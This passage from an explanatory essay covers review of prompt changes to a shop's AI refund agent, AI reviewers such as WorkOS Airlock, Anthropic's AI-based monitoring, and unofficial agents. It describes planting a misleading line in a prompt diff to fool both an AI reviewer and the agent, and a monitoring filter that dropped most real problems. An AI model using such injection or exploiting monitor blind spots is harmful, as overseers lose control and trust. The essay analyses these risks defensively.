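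Approvers from an affected team know things the proposer doesn't, as when the payments approver realised that a higher refund limit would set off the daily alert. They also have their own interests. The payments team gets the blame for a bad refund but little credit for a shorter support queue, so it has a reason to refuse the change. If the team had to name the harm it expected, the proposer could test for it.

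Automated tests could remove many harmful changes before a person sees them. If they caught five of the ten and people caught 70% of the rest, one or two would go live. But the changes that tests miss may also look harmless to people, as Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code did. If people caught only 40% of what the tests missed, three harmful changes would go live, as many as with careful reviewers and no tests.

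### Letting an AI system decide

AI reviewers could read every request with the same attention at any hour. WorkOS demonstrated one, Airlock, in August 2026. Airlock judges what an agent is trying to do on a particular run, then approves the action, refuses it, asks for more information or refers it to a person. In the demonstration, an engineer wrote rules for an agent's email in plain English. Airlock's rule builder turned them into fixed rules about which operations the agent could call and rules that need a model to judge, for example, whether a message contains financial data.

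Airlock let the agent send a manager a message about planning. When the agent tried to send a colleague a summary that included spending on AI tokens, Airlock blocked it because the rules prohibited sending financial data. The agent then tried to email the whole staff. The rules required an administrator's approval for any mailing list the agent had never used before, so Airlock requested approval in Slack, and the administrator gave it.

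WorkOS describes Airlock as a control on agents' actions and doesn't mention changes to their configuration, but a similar reviewer could plausibly check prompt diffs. Its most useful option may be to ask for more information, since missing evidence makes prompt diffs hard to judge. For example, it could return the support team's edit and request tests on old orders before a person spent any time on it. Three successful requests at the seller's own event don't show how often such a system is wrong, and WorkOS publishes no error rate with them.

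An attacker can also try to manipulate the reviewer. WorkOS acknowledges that the material a model is judging can influence it, and relies on the fixed rules to apply whatever the model concludes. Michael and Roesner likewise note that AI guardrails are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. The danger is especially clear with prompt diffs because the text under review already consists of instructions. Somebody could add a line such as "legal has already checked this paragraph", which would mislead first the reviewer and then the refund agent. The shop could let the AI reviewer refuse, question or refer a change, but never approve one that the policy assigns to a person.

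An AI reviewer that cannot approve requests can still do damage if it decides which ones people see. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models with two stages of AI review, after which researchers read about 50 records a week. thezvi reports that the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the real problems. thezvi considers these losses tolerable if they are random, because enough real cases still get through to reveal a problem, but worrying if they follow a pattern. A company that filters requests this way should therefore also show people a random sample of the requests the filter marked as safe.

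An AI reviewer can search far beyond the diff, which few human approvers would have time to do for every request. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment (models acting against people's intentions) misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In 24 minutes it found, among other faults, that one part was more reassuring than the full record justified, according to The Next Web. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The model also pointed out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing claims about Claude models. A milder form of that problem could affect the shop, because a reviewer built on the refund agent's own model might interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way the agent does and miss the problem.

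It isn't clear how much Anthropic still relies on people to review code. Clinton wrote in July 2026 that more than half the code Anthropic's staff submit for review comes from an internal agent similar to Claude Tag, and that a human reviews it before it is merged. thezvi notes that Anthropic now has Claude Opus 4.8 check proposed code, and infers from the August report that humans no longer do most of the reviewing.

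### The cost of delay

People who find approval too slow may stop asking for it. Clinton thinks most unofficial use of agents begins because the approved route is slow, and warns that refusing requests for agents also leads employees to adopt them unofficially. The company then has no record of what an agent does and usually no way to switch it off.

At the shop, a marketing writer who has waited two days to change a sentence might connect a personal agent to the customer inbox instead. Clinton thinks that at many organisations the most likely threat from agents is a data leak through personal agents that connect separate systems without enough oversight. Strict control of the refund agent could therefore push work to a more dangerous one.

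If one in five wrongly refused changes in the 500-change example led somebody to set up an unofficial agent, the careful reviewers would cause about five unofficial agents while stopping seven harmful changes. The tired and suspicious reviewers would stop the same seven but cause about 15 unofficial agents. An unofficial agent couldn't issue refunds, because the payments service would reject it, but it could hold copies of customers' messages for months.

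The best response is to make the official route faster, as automatic approval of low-risk edits already does. In one useful precedent, Anthropic staff who weren't engineers used Claude Code to build compliance agents on an internal platform, where the company could see them. Clinton also recommends looking for conditions that would make a proposed agent acceptable, instead of simply approving or rejecting it. An approver could tell the support team, "Yes, if year-old orders still go to support." Many changes that would otherwise be wrongly refused would then only be delayed.

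Clinton gives no figures for how often delay leads to unofficial agents, and Anthropic sells the kind of agent that a company might approve instead. Some employees will avoid asking because they expect a refusal, even if answers come faster, so the shop also needs limits on which programs can reach its customer data. Clinton doesn't recommend approving every request, because a company's first serious incident with an agent is likely to set back its whole use of AI.

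The shop can look for signs of the problem in the broker's records by measuring how long requests wait and how many people abandon them. If marketing used to propose five edits a month and now proposes none, it may have nothing to change, but somebody should ask whether it is using something else instead.
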